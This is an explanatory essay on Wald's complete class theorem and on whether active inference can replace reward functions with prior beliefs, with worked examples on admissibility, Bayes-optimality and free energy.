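# The complete class theorem and the claim that any reward function can be recast as prior beliefs

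## Rewards, beliefs and the proposal to replace one with the other

The complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, is a result in mathematical statistics about rules for acting on data. Roughly, if no other rule does at least as well as yours in every possible situation and better in some, then, under certain conditions, yours is the best rule for somebody with some particular set of prior beliefs. Decades later the theorem entered neuroscience through work on active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour that Karl Friston and his collaborators developed without a reward function. An active inference agent has beliefs about what will happen to it and acts to make them come true. Anyone who thinks of behaviour as the pursuit of reward will suspect that the theory leaves something out, but some of its proponents cite Wald to argue that prior beliefs can do whatever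 a reward function does.

### The usual picture of choice

Decision theory, as economists and philosophers teach it, explains a choice by two things: what the agent believes and what the agent wants. Beliefs are probabilities. Wants are utilities, numbers that score how good each outcome is. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, points out that utility measures desire and not pleasure, since a person may want the fair outcome although a different one would make her happier. To evaluate an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

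EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) u(o)

A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. For example, the expected utility of a picnic falls as rain becomes more likely, even though the agent dislikes getting wet just as much as before.

Different fields have different words for the score. Statisticians, including Wald, use losses, and a loss is a utility with its sign flipped. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, the usual word is reward, meaning utility that arrives step by step. The agent tries to maximise the total u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

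Utility has no natural zero and no natural unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff fit these preferences. So do 1, 4 and 5, and any other set obtained by multiplying these utilities by a positive number and adding a constant. Probabilities can't be rescaled this way, because they must sum to one. Turning utilities into probabilities therefore requires a scale that the preferences don't supply.

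### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Beliefs ought to change with evidence, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for changing them. Write s for a state of the world that the agent cannot see and o for something it observes. Then

p(s | o) = p(o | s) p(s) / p(o)

Here p(s) is the prior, the agent's belief about s before the observation. The likelihood p(o | s) is the probability of the observation if s were the true state. The posterior p(s | o) is the agent's belief about s after the observation. The denominator p(o) is the probability of the observation averaged over all states.

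In Rescorla's example, John wonders whether he has a disease that affects 2.5% of people. The test comes back positive for 5% of healthy people and negative for 5% of people with the disease, so the probability of a positive result is 0.95 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.975 = 0.0725. John tests positive, so his posterior probability of having the disease is 0.95 × 0.025 / 0.0725, or about 0.33. He probably does not have it, because healthy people so outnumber sick ones that most positive results are false.

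John must now decide whether to take a treatment. In this invented example, treatment carries a loss of 20 whether he is ill or not. Going without it carries a loss of 100 if he is ill and nothing if he is well. Before the test, the expected loss of doing nothing is 0.025 × 100 = 2.5, so he does nothing. After a positive result it is about 33, which is more than 20, so he takes the treatment. After a negative result it would have been about 0.1.

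Anna minds the disease half as much as John does (a loss of 50 if she is ill and goes without treatment) but thinks that one in eleven people like her has it. A positive result raises her probability to about 0.66, so her expected loss from doing nothing is again about 33, and she takes the treatment. After a negative result, or with no test, she does nothing, as John does. Someone who saw only their choices could not tell which of them had the stronger aversion and which the stronger suspicion. The calculation multiplies probabilities by losses, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, describe more generally how one can shift weight between probabilities and returns in suitable ways without changing the agent's preferences, because an expectation treats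 the two alike.

Anna's prior differs from John's, but she still has a loss function. The example therefore shows that some of what looks like desire could be belief, but not that belief can replace desire entirely.

### Surprise, entropy and divergence

In information theory, the surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p. An event that is certain to happen has zero surprise, and surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) warn in *The free energy principle for action and perception* that the term has caused much confusion, since it has nothing to do with feeling surprised. It measures only how atypical an event is under a given distribution.

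A lizard that is either warm or cold might have a model of its own life that gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. Being warm then has a surprise of 0.11 and being cold a surprise of 2.30. Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, and here it is 0.33. A fifty-fifty distribution has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes. Suppose the lizard has settled in a spot where it is in fact cold half the time. Call this actual distribution Q and the one in its model P. The divergence of Q from P is

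D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(o) ln [Q(o) / P(o)]

and it gives the extra surprise, on average, that comes from expecting P when Q is what happens. The lizard's average surprise is 1.20. The spot's own unpredictability accounts for 0.69 of that, and the divergence is the remaining 0.51. It would be zero if the two distributions matched, and it can never be negative. It is also not symmetric. Swap Q and P in the formula and the answer is 0.37.

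### Free energy

A generative model combines a prior over hidden states with a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. John's model has two states and two observations. In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) stresses that the hypothesis is that the brain computes as if it had such a model, which need not be explicitly represented anywhere in the brain.

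With the model in hand, the surprise of an observation is −ln p(o). The trouble is p(o), which is a sum over every hidden state. John has two of those. An animal looking at a landscape has an astronomical number, and the sum is out of reach. The way round it, which came from physics and then from machine learning, is to bring in an approximate belief q(s) that the agent can adjust, and to compute the variational free energy:

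F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)] = −ln p(o) + D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o))

The first form needs only the approximate belief and the generative model, since p(o, s) is the likelihood times the prior. The second form shows why free energy is useful. Free energy is the surprise plus a divergence, and because a divergence is never negative, free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Adjusting q to lower F narrows the gap between them, which reaches zero when q is the exact posterior.

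In John's case, a positive test has a surprise of 2.62. If he ignores the result and keeps his belief at 0.025, his free energy is 2.92, and the excess of 0.30 is the divergence between his belief and the correct one. If he updates to 0.33, free energy falls to its minimum of 2.62. Gershman points out that minimising free energy is the same as Bayesian inference when q can be any distribution. Practical versions restrict q to a convenient family, so their answers can differ from the exact Bayesian ones.

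### Changing the world to fit the belief

Active inference extends the minimisation of free energy from perception to action. When the lizard is cold, its observation has a surprise of 2.30, and changing its beliefs about why it is cold cannot bring free energy below that. Crawling into the sun can, because the next observation is then likely to be warmth, which has a surprise of 0.11. An agent can reduce free energy either by adjusting its beliefs to fit what it senses or by acting so that what it senses fits its model.

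Buckley and colleagues give the example of a fish. Fish that are doing well are typically in water, so being out of water is a high-surprise event, and a fish that keeps surprise low stays in the water and lives. Some expectations in an organism's model, they add, are hard constraints that it must satisfy through action because perception cannot, and these in effect encode the organism's desires. They note that this assumes the constraints are good for survival, perhaps because they evolved.

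So the word "belief" now covers two rather different things. John's belief about his disease should change when the test comes back. The lizard's belief that it will be warm should change little, however many cold mornings it has, because a lizard that learned to expect cold would lose its reason to look for the sun. In *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (2014), the agent chooses the outcomes it considers most plausible, but it also believes that its actions will lead to good outcomes, and this second belief contains its preferences.

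Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, illustrate the idea with a standard control problem, the mountain car. A car has to park halfway up the side of a valley, but its engine is too weak to climb there directly. It has to drive up the opposite slope first and use the momentum from the way down. In reinforcement learning one would attach a reward to the parking place. Friston and colleagues instead give the agent a prior belief that at the end it will be standing still there. They divide the problem into 1,024 combinations of position and velocity, with five strengths of push. The agent treats its future pushes as unknowns, infers which ones would lead to that ending from where the car is now, and acts on what it has inferred.

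### The claim

Friston and colleagues complain that reward functions explain too little, because optimal behaviour is defined as behaviour that maximises value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They argue that replacing value with prior beliefs breaks the circle, since one can ask how the beliefs themselves came about, and they point to slower processes of the same kind, the slowest being natural selection. One could also ask where a reward function came from and give much the same answer. But the proposal doesn't depend on this complaint. It requires that prior beliefs can replace reward functions without losing anything, and Friston and colleagues are definite that prior beliefs can specify any optimal policy.

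In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) use the term "eliminative" for replacing reward as a motivator with prior beliefs about the outcomes an agent works towards. In practice, they say, this means assigning high prior probability to outcomes that a reinforcement learner would find rewarding and low probability to those it would find punishing.

The claim is that, for any reward function, some set of prior beliefs would make an agent behave the same way. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, draws a similar claim from what he calls "one reading" of the complete class theorem, namely that for any pair of a reward function and a set of choices, there are prior beliefs that make the choices optimal. His caution is justified, partly because of the theorem itself and partly because present-day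 active inference agents choose by expected free energy, which places a value on gaining information that a reward maximiser's objective does not include.

The claim has two different supports, which are easily confused. The first is Wald's theorem, which Friston and colleagues cite as showing that any decision rule that no other rule beats across the board is optimal for at least one pair of a prior and a cost function. The prior here is a belief about the state of the world, like John's about his disease, and the cost function remains separate. The second is an identity, or in Gershman's view a postulate, that sets the utility of an outcome equal to the logarithm of its prior probability. This prior is a belief about outcomes, like the lizard's about warmth, and it replaces the cost function entirely. Everybody accepts Wald's theorem, but it gives no reason to accept the identity, which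 someone could still consider a mere change of notation or a mistake about what beliefs are.

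## What Wald's complete class theorem proves

John knew that 2.5% of people have his disease, so he could work out the expected loss of each act and choose the act with the lowest. Wald's theorem is about people who have to act on data without a prior. Rougier (2017) explains in *Statistical Decision Theory* that frequentist statisticians are averse to prior distributions and so need another way to choose between rules. Wald compared how well rules perform in each state the world might be in and discarded any rule that some other rule improves on, and his theorem concerns the rules that remain.

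### Rules and their risks

A decision problem of this kind has a set of states, one of which is true, and a set of acts. The agent sees an observation o, whose probability in state s is the likelihood p(o | s). A loss L(s, a) measures how bad act a is when s is true. A decision rule δ assigns an act δ(o) to every possible observation o.

Suppose a train leaves from platform 1 or platform 2 and a passenger has to pick one. She loses 1 if she picks the wrong platform and nothing otherwise. The departure board gives her a signal that is correct 80% of the time, whichever platform is the true one. With two possible signals and two acts, she has four rules: follow the signal, do the opposite, always go to platform 1, or always go to platform 2.

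The risk function of a rule is its average loss in each state:

R(s, δ) = Σ p(o | s) L(s, δ(o))

where the sum runs over observations. If the train leaves from platform 1, the signal misleads a passenger who follows it 20% of the time, so her risk in state 1 is 0.2, and by the same reasoning it is 0.2 in state 2. If she always goes to platform 1, her risk is 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. None of this needs a prior.

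| Decision rule | Risk in state 1 | Risk in state 2 | Prior probabilities of state 1 that make it optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always go to platform 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Always go to platform 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |

One rule dominates another if its risk is at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. In the table, following the signal dominates doing the opposite, and the other three rules are admissible. Always going to platform 1 is admissible because no other rule has zero risk in state 1, even though the passenger never looks at the board. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) call the criterion "admittedly weak" in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*.

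Calling a rule inadmissible implies only that some better rule exists. Rougier warns that an admissible rule need not dominate an inadmissible one. If the train leaves from platform 2, a passenger who always goes to platform 1 has a higher expected loss (1) than one who does the opposite of the signal (0.8). Doing the opposite of the signal is still inadmissible, because following the signal is better.

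### Why the agent must be allowed to toss a coin

The theorem also requires randomised rules, which pick one of the ordinary rules at random. A passenger who tosses a fair coin to decide between following the signal and always going to platform 1 has a risk of 0.1 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, halfway between the risks of the two rules.

*Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods*, a set of lecture notes from Simon Fraser University, gives the example of a commuter who can drive, cycle, take public transit or stay home. Driving costs 3 in the rain and 5 in the sun, cycling costs 8 and 0, transit costs 5 and 2, and staying home costs 25 either way. The commuter observes nothing before choosing, so the risks are just the costs. Staying home is inadmissible and the other options are admissible. A commuter who is 90% sure of sun should cycle, one who thinks sun and rain equally likely should take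 transit, and one who is 90% sure of rain should drive.

If transit instead costs 6.5 in the rain, neither driving nor cycling dominates it, because driving costs more in the sun and cycling costs more in the rain. But transit is no longer the best choice for any prior, because it beats cycling only if the probability of sun is below 0.43 and beats driving only if that probability is above 0.54. If the commuter could not randomise, transit would be admissible but optimal for no prior, and the theorem would be false. If she can randomise, a lottery that picks the car 40% of the time and the bike 60% of the time has an expected cost of 2 in the sun and 6 in the rain. This lottery dominates transit, so transit is inadmissible.

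### The theorem and its proof

Wald's theorem proves that, for finitely many states and a given loss and likelihood, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior over the states. Thomas Ferguson's 1967 textbook *Mathematical Statistics* has the standard treatment, and Rougier gives a short version.

Each rule can be drawn as a point whose horizontal coordinate is its risk in state 1 and whose vertical coordinate is its risk in state 2. The passenger's four rules are the corners of a rhombus. Following the signal is the corner nearest the origin, doing the opposite is the furthest, and the two rules that ignore the signal are the other corners. A mixture of two rules lies on the line segment between them, so randomised rules fill in the rhombus. This set of points, called the risk set, is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

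The points below and to the left of an admissible rule's point, where the risk would be lower in both states, form a quadrant. No available rule lies there, since it would dominate the admissible one. The quadrant and the risk set are both convex and do not overlap, so by the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, a straight line runs between them. The line has to pass through the rule's own point, because that point is in the risk set and is also the corner of the quadrant.

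This line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the quadrant. It must slope downwards, or at the extremes be horizontal or vertical, so we can write it as

π r₁ + (1 − π) r₂ = c

where r₁ and r₂ are the risks in the two states, c is a constant and π is some number between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is the expected loss of a rule for someone who gives state 1 a prior probability of π. Every rule on the line has an expected loss of c. Every other available rule is on the upper side of it, where the expected loss is higher. The admissible rule therefore has the lowest expected loss that anyone with that prior could achieve, which is what it means to be Bayes-optimal.

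So the slope of the line, −π/(1 − π), determines the prior π. With three states the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. Its coefficients cannot be negative, for the same reason as before, and we can scale them to sum to one, which makes them a probability distribution over the states.

The Simon Fraser notes work in the opposite direction, from a prior to a rule. The prior fixes the slope of the line, which moves from the lower left until it touches the risk set at the Bayes-optimal rule. For a passenger who thinks the two platforms equally likely, the slope is −1 and the line first meets the rhombus at (0.2, 0.2). The edge from there to (0, 1) has a slope of −4, which corresponds to a prior of 0.8 on platform 1, and the edge to (1, 0) has a slope of −1/4, which corresponds to 0.2. A line with a slope between these touches the rhombus only at the corner, so following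 the signal is optimal for every prior from 0.2 to 0.8. At exactly 0.8, the passenger is indifferent between following the signal, always going to platform 1 and any mixture of the two.

We can check this against Bayes' theorem. Suppose a passenger is 90% sure of platform 1 and the board shows platform 2. Her posterior probability for platform 1 is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, so she goes to platform 1 despite the board. If she had started at 80%, her posterior would be 0.5. The two methods always agree because the expected loss of a rule is a sum with one term for each observation, and we can minimise each term separately by choosing the act with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. Rougier calls this "astounding", since it turns a search over all rules into a separate small problem for each observation.

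Doing the opposite of the signal has an expected loss of 0.8 under every prior, while following it has an expected loss of 0.2. So no downward-sloping line touches the rhombus first at its far corner.

### What sort of prior it is

The prior that the theorem provides is usually not unique. If we see the passenger follow the signal and know her loss, we can infer only that her prior is between 0.2 and 0.8. For John, who takes the treatment if and only if his test is positive, the same calculation with his losses gives a wide range, from about 1.3% to 83%, that includes his actual prior of 2.5%.

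The agent doesn't even need to have a prior. It could use minimax, which Wald also studied, and pick the rule whose worst risk over all the states is lowest. The Simon Fraser notes work out the minimax rule for the commuter, with transit back at its original cost. She takes the car with probability 3/5 and transit with probability 2/5, which costs 3.8 on average whether it rains or not. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely would expect the car and transit to cost 3.8 each and would be happy with any mixture of them, including this one. So the cautious commuter behaves as if she held that belief, although she has formed no opinion about the weather.

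Kuzmics (2017) argues in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences inconsistent with subjective expected utility but always chooses as if she were maximising it. The theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't show that anyone actually holds the prior.

### The converse

Conversely, a Bayes-optimal rule is admissible if the prior gives every state a positive probability. If another rule dominated it, that rule would have risk at least as low in every state and lower in some state. Since the prior gives that state a positive probability, averaging the risks over the prior would give the other rule a lower expected loss, which contradicts the first rule's optimality.

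The condition on the prior is necessary. Suppose the passenger could also wait on platform 1 with headphones on, so that if her train leaves from platform 2 she misses the next one as well and loses 2. If she is certain that the train leaves from platform 1, this is as good as waiting there without headphones, so it is Bayes-optimal for her. But it is inadmissible, because waiting without headphones is equally good in state 1 and better in state 2. Lecture notes from the Hebrew University give a similar abstract example, in which the risk set is a square and a prior that gives one state zero probability makes an entire side of it optimal. According to the notes, a rule that is the only optimal one for its prior is admissible, even if that prior rules out some states.

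In Rougier's wording of the theorem, a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some positive prior, meaning one that rules out no state. This is right when there are finitely many ordinary rules to mix, as in the passenger's case, but it can fail with a continuum of acts. Suppose the state is either 0 or 1, the act is a guess anywhere from 0 to 1, and the loss is the squared error. Guessing 0 is admissible because it is the only guess with no loss in state 0. But the best guess under any prior is the prior probability of state 1, so guessing 0 is optimal only if the prior rules out state 1. Wald's theorem still holds, because it allows such priors.

 

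The name "complete class" comes from a slightly stronger statement. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it, so nothing is lost by ignoring the rules outside. The Hebrew University notes prove that for finitely many states the Bayes-optimal rules form a complete class, provided that the risk set is bounded from below and contains its own lower boundary. Both conditions hold automatically when there are finitely many observations and acts, as in the station platform example. Duanmu and Roy (2016) give a simple example where the conditions fail in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. There is one state, the agent names a number above zero and no greater than one, and the loss is that number. Naming half the number would always give a smaller loss, so every rule is inadmissible and none is optimal.

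### Infinitely many states

Most problems in statistics have infinitely many states, since the unknown quantity could be any number in some range. Wald's two 1947 papers already dealt with such problems, including sequential ones, in which the statistician decides after each observation whether to take another. Wald had to make strong assumptions, mainly that the set of states is compact, which for a range of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. He also assumed that the loss varies continuously with the state.

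Wald's 1949 paper *Statistical Decision Functions* (his 1950 book has the same title) notes that even the family of all normal distributions with variance 1 fails the compactness condition. Wald replaced that condition with weaker ones and dropped the requirement that the loss be continuous, partly to allow a loss of 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. These weaker conditions give a weaker conclusion. Duanmu and Roy explain in their survey of this work that without compactness the Bayes-optimal rules generally do not form a complete class. Wald therefore turned to rules that are "Bayes in the wide sense". For such a rule, and for any margin however small, there is a prior under which the rule's expected loss is within that margin of the lowest possible.

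The standard example uses the normal distribution. Someone has to estimate an unknown number s from a measurement o, which has a normally distributed error of variance 1. The loss is the square of the error in the estimate. The obvious rule is to report o, and its risk is 1 for every s. With several measurements, one would report the sample mean, and the argument is the same.

Is this rule Bayes-optimal for some prior? With squared error the best estimate is the posterior mean, and for normal errors Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, gives a convenient formula for it:

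posterior mean = o + g′(o)/g(o)

Here g is the probability density of the measurement, averaged over the prior, and g′ is its slope. For the posterior mean to equal o everywhere, g would have to be flat along the whole number line. No probability density can be, because the area under it would be infinite. So the rule is not optimal for any proper prior, meaning one whose total probability is one. The measurement is also unbiased, meaning it is correct on average in every state. Bickel and Blackwell's *A Note on Bayes Estimates* cites a general theorem that, with squared error, an unbiased estimate can be Bayes-optimal only if its expected loss is zero.

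The rule is, however, a limit of Bayes-optimal ones. If the prior is normal, centred on zero with standard deviation k, the posterior mean is the measurement multiplied by k²/(k² + 1), which is 0.9 for k = 3 and 0.99 for k = 10. These estimates shrink the measurement towards zero. Hoff (2013), in *Bayes estimators*, works out when such shrinking has a lower risk than reporting the measurement. Multiplying by 0.9 has a lower risk if s is within about 4.4 of zero, and a higher risk beyond that. As k grows, the prior spreads out and the multiplier approaches 1. The expected loss of reporting the measurement then exceeds the optimum by only 1/(k² + 1), or about 0.01 at k = 10.

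That gap lets us prove that the rule is admissible. Suppose another rule dominated it. Because the risks vary continuously with s, the other rule would be better by at least some fixed amount over some interval of states. The wide normal prior gives that interval a probability that shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so the other rule's expected advantage would shrink no faster than 1/k. But no rule's expected advantage can exceed 1/(k² + 1), which shrinks much faster, so a large enough k gives a contradiction. Statisticians call this argument Blyth's method.

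With two unknown numbers, each with its own measurement, the probability of a fixed region shrinks like 1/k², as fast as the gap. The simple argument no longer works, but a more careful choice of priors still proves the rule admissible. With three numbers, the probability shrinks like 1/k³, and no choice of priors helps because the rule is inadmissible. Charles Stein surprised statisticians by proving this in the 1950s. For d ≥ 3 numbers, the estimator he later published with Willard James multiplies the measurements by 1 − (d − 2)/|o|², where |o|² is the sum of their squares, and its total risk is lower for every possible s. If there are ten true values and all are zero, the risk is 2 instead of 10.

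Reporting the measurements is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules in every dimension. It is never Bayes-optimal for a proper prior, and it is admissible only in dimensions one and two. With infinitely many states, neither admissibility nor Bayes-optimality implies the other without further conditions. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) restates the theorem separately for two cases. With finitely many states, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Under broader assumptions, every admissible rule is either Bayes-optimal or a limit of Bayes-optimal rules.

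A missing endpoint can cause the same failure as an infinite range. Duanmu and Roy consider a single toss of a coin whose probability of heads is greater than zero and at most one. The agent must estimate that probability, again with squared error. The rule of always answering zero is admissible, because any other rule does worse when the true probability is small enough. But no prior leads to this rule, because an agent with a prior would answer with the posterior mean, which must be above zero. Duanmu and Roy show that this failure does not occur if the set of states is compact and the risks vary continuously.

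The converse, that Bayes-optimal rules are admissible, also becomes less reliable. In *On a Proper Bayes, but Inadmissible Estimator*, Bhagwat and Marchand (2020) found an estimator that is Bayes-optimal for a proper prior but that another rule dominates. A prior that rules out no state, a finite expected loss and continuous risk functions together exclude such cases.

### Finitely many observations

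When the agent can make only finitely many different observations, a complete class theorem holds for most estimation problems, even if there are infinitely many states. Brown (1981) proved this in *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces*. He describes the class in steps, each with its own prior.

Suppose a coin is tossed three times, and its probability of heads, p, is estimated by the number of heads divided by three, with squared error as the loss. Under a prior split between a coin that always lands heads and one that never does, the best estimate is 0 after no heads and 1 after three. One or two heads cannot happen under this prior, so any estimate is optimal in those cases. The next step is to consider only those cases, in which the number of heads is two with probability p and one with probability 1 − p. With a prior that treats all values of p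 as equally likely, the posterior mean is 1/3 after one head and 2/3 after two. Together, the two priors produce the whole rule, and both are proper.

The first prior alone satisfies the theorem as worded, because it makes the rule Bayes-optimal. But it does so only by giving no guidance about half of the possible counts. An agent can be Bayes-optimal in this weak sense even if her prior explains very little of what she does.

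More recently, Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser found a version that needs no such conditions. They extend the number system with infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number, and allow priors to use them. A rule is then admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal, compared with the other ordinary rules, for a prior that gives every state a positive weight, which may be infinitesimal. In this sense, admissibility and Bayes-optimality always coincide, if one accepts beliefs that no ordinary probability distribution can express.

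### What is fixed and what is found

Anyone who applies the theorem has to supply four things:

- the states, and the assumption that nothing the agent does affects which of them is true
- the acts open to the agent
- the likelihood of each observation in each state
- the loss for each act in each state

The theorem then supplies only a prior over those states. Rougier's statement of it takes the model, the acts and the loss as given. Wald described the loss as what the statistician suffers if she makes a certain decision and a certain distribution is the true one.

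Wald's framework assumes that the act doesn't affect the state. The passenger cannot make the train leave from platform 1 by going there, and John's decision about treatment doesn't alter whether he was ill when he took the test. But whether the lizard is warm depends on whether it crawls into the sun. To fit the lizard into the framework, we would take as the state something it cannot influence, such as where the sun is shining. The loss would depend on the lizard's warmth, which would be a consequence of the state and the act together. The prior that the theorem supplies would then be a belief about where the sun is shining, not a belief that the lizard will be warm.

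The loss matters just as much, because the theorem has no content without a fixed loss. Friston and colleagues describe a rule as optimal for at least one pair of a prior and a cost function. If we can choose both, such a pair exists for any rule, and showing this requires neither convexity nor a separating line. Suppose the loss is 1 for every act in every state. Then every rule has a risk of 1 everywhere, no rule dominates any other, and all of them are optimal for every prior.

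Losses that aren't constant can also make the passenger's behaviour optimal. Suppose she wants to miss her train, so she loses 1 for picking the correct platform and nothing for picking the wrong one. Doing the opposite of the signal now has risks of (0.2, 0.2) and is optimal for every prior from 0.2 to 0.8, whereas no prior makes it optimal under the original loss. Somebody who sees only what she does, and can assign her any loss, will never find her irrational.

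Whether a rule is admissible also depends on the loss. For example, doing the opposite of the signal is inadmissible if a passenger wants to catch her train, but admissible if she wants to miss it. So one cannot identify the rules the theorem applies to without first specifying the loss.

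## How active inference authors use the theorem

An experimenter can observe a person's choices but not the beliefs and preferences behind them. *Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) treats inferring those beliefs and preferences as the inverse of decision theory. It cites the complete class theorem to show that this inverse problem always has a solution, because any admissible decision rule is optimal under some prior and some loss function. The paper adds that the solution is never unique, which is true if only because doubling every loss changes no choice. John and Anna, who take the same treatment for different reasons, are a more interesting example of this non-uniqueness.

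The paper states the theorem for any admissible decision rule in its introduction, and for "any given policy or decision-rule" in its methods section. The second version is also true, but only because the loss function can vary. Under either wording, behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs from preferences, so the experimenter has to make assumptions about the form of both and then estimate them together. The procedure therefore doesn't eliminate the loss function, which still has to be estimated.

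The 2010 paper, which Friston wrote with five others, used the theorem as a reason to estimate the loss with care. In 2012, he and two others used the same lack of uniqueness to support doing without a loss function. They wrote that different combinations of prior and cost function can reproduce the same decisions, and that "in one sense, this duality is resolved" if one replaces the cost functions with prior beliefs about state transitions, that is, about how one state follows another.

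### Writing the solution into the prior

The 2012 paper describes how to make the replacement, starting with an ordinary reward problem. The problem has states, actions, a probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward for being in each state. The value of a state is its reward plus the expected value of the next state if the agent acts optimally.

Suppose a lizard has three moves left before dusk. It can be in its burrow, on a cold path, or on a sunny rock at the other end of the path, and with each move it either stays or goes to a neighbouring place. A move that ends in the burrow earns 1, one that ends on the path earns 0, and one that ends on the rock earns 5. We can find the best policy by working backwards. With one move left, the lizard can earn at most 1 from the burrow and 5 from the path or the rock. With two moves left, it can earn at most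 5 from the burrow and 10 from the path or the rock. With three moves left, a lizard in the burrow can earn at most 1 + 5 = 6 if it stays and 0 + 10 = 10 if it leaves. Its best policy is to go to the path, then to the rock, and stay there.

Next we write this solution into the lizard's model of the world. If a*(s) is the best action in state s, the model's transition probabilities are

P(s′ | s) = T(s′ | s, a*(s))

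The left-hand side is what the lizard expects to happen, and the right-hand side is what would happen if it followed the best policy. Friston and colleagues make the two sides equal by giving the model adjustable parameters and a prior that puts all its mass on the values for which the equation holds. The lizard is now certain that it will go from the burrow to the path, from the path to the rock, and then stay at the rock.

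The lizard then infers where it is, predicts where it will be next, and picks the action whose sensory result would be least surprising on average given that prediction. Suppose its senses identify its location correctly 90% of the time and report each of the other two places 5% of the time. In the burrow, it expects to be on the path next, so sensing the path would have a surprise of 0.11 and sensing either of the other places a surprise of 3.00. Its average surprise would be 0.39 if it went to the path and 2.85 if it stayed, so it goes to the path.

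That last step doesn't refer to the rewards, but we had already used them to solve the problem. If the rock had earned only 0.5, the best policy would have been to stay in the burrow, and we would have had to write a different prior. The lizard could not have changed the prior itself, because no evidence can shift a prior that puts all its mass on one value. It would go to the rock even if a cloud had settled over it for good. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that active inference can implement any optimal policy but "does not solve the optimal control problem explicitly". They also count it as an advantage that prior beliefs avoid the difficulty of reaching distant rewards, but in this construction we dealt with that difficulty beforehand, when we solved for the best policy.

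The construction would work just as well with a bad policy. A prior under which the rock leads to the path and the path leads to the burrow would produce a lizard that flees the sun. So the construction does not use admissibility or any other part of Wald's theorem.

A prior built from the optimal policy also reproduces that policy less reliably than the paper claims. Friston and colleagues write that the agent will do just what the optimal policy prescribes, because it brings about the observation it considers most likely. This is guaranteed if each action has one definite result that the agent can observe without error, but it can fail when results depend on chance. For example, an agent may be offered a free lottery ticket that wins 100 with probability 0.4. Accepting is the best policy, so the prior assigns probability 0.6 to ending up with nothing and 0.4 to ending up with 100. Ending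 up with nothing is more likely, and refusing the ticket is the most reliable way to bring it about. If the agent's observation of the result is 95% accurate, accepting has an average surprise of 1.47 and refusing has one of 1.26, so the agent refuses.

Friston and colleagues also argue that priors can do more than rewards can. Walking and handwriting have a circular component, but a value function defined on states can only move an agent toward states of higher value, not in a circle. A prior over transitions doesn't have this limit, since it specifies what to do at every point. But the limit applies only to rewards attached to states. A reward attached to moves, such as 1 for every clockwise step, would also lead an agent to walk in circles.

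In the second construction, the car in the valley has a prior belief only about where it will be at the end, and it has to infer for itself which pushes would get it there. This prior replaces the reward for parking.

### Later versions of the claim

Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) apply the theorem to neural networks in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*. They write that, as a corollary, any neural network that minimises a cost function can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference under some prior beliefs. They infer that the network's cost function, which depends on its inputs, activity and connection strengths, is equivalent to a variational free energy.

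Isomura and colleagues need the network's internal states to encode beliefs. Wald's theorem doesn't establish this, because an agent can choose as if it held a prior without holding one, as the cautious commuter did. Two systems can also make identical choices with very different internal states.

"Canonical neural networks perform active inference" concedes that the theorem does not specify the form of the generative model, and most of the paper is about finding one. It considers networks with a middle layer whose neurons feed back on each other and an output layer that acts on the environment, and assumes that activity and learning both reduce a common cost. It then defines a generative model in which binary hidden states change in response to the agent's decisions and generate its observations, and shows that the model's free energy has the same form as the network's cost. Simulations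 in mazes check the result. The equivalence holds for the class of networks defined in the paper and does not depend on Wald's theorem.

Isomura and colleagues also keep something like a loss. Their networks learn partly from a delayed signal between 0 and 1 that adjusts the connections, as a chemical such as dopamine might. In the generative model, this signal indicates how badly things are going, and the network learns to make decisions that keep it low. The penalty is therefore another variable in the model. Isomura and colleagues also note that a network's behaviour is optimal for a task only if its prior beliefs about starting states and decisions match the true ones, and is biased otherwise, so "Bayes-optimal" here means optimal under the network's own assumptions.

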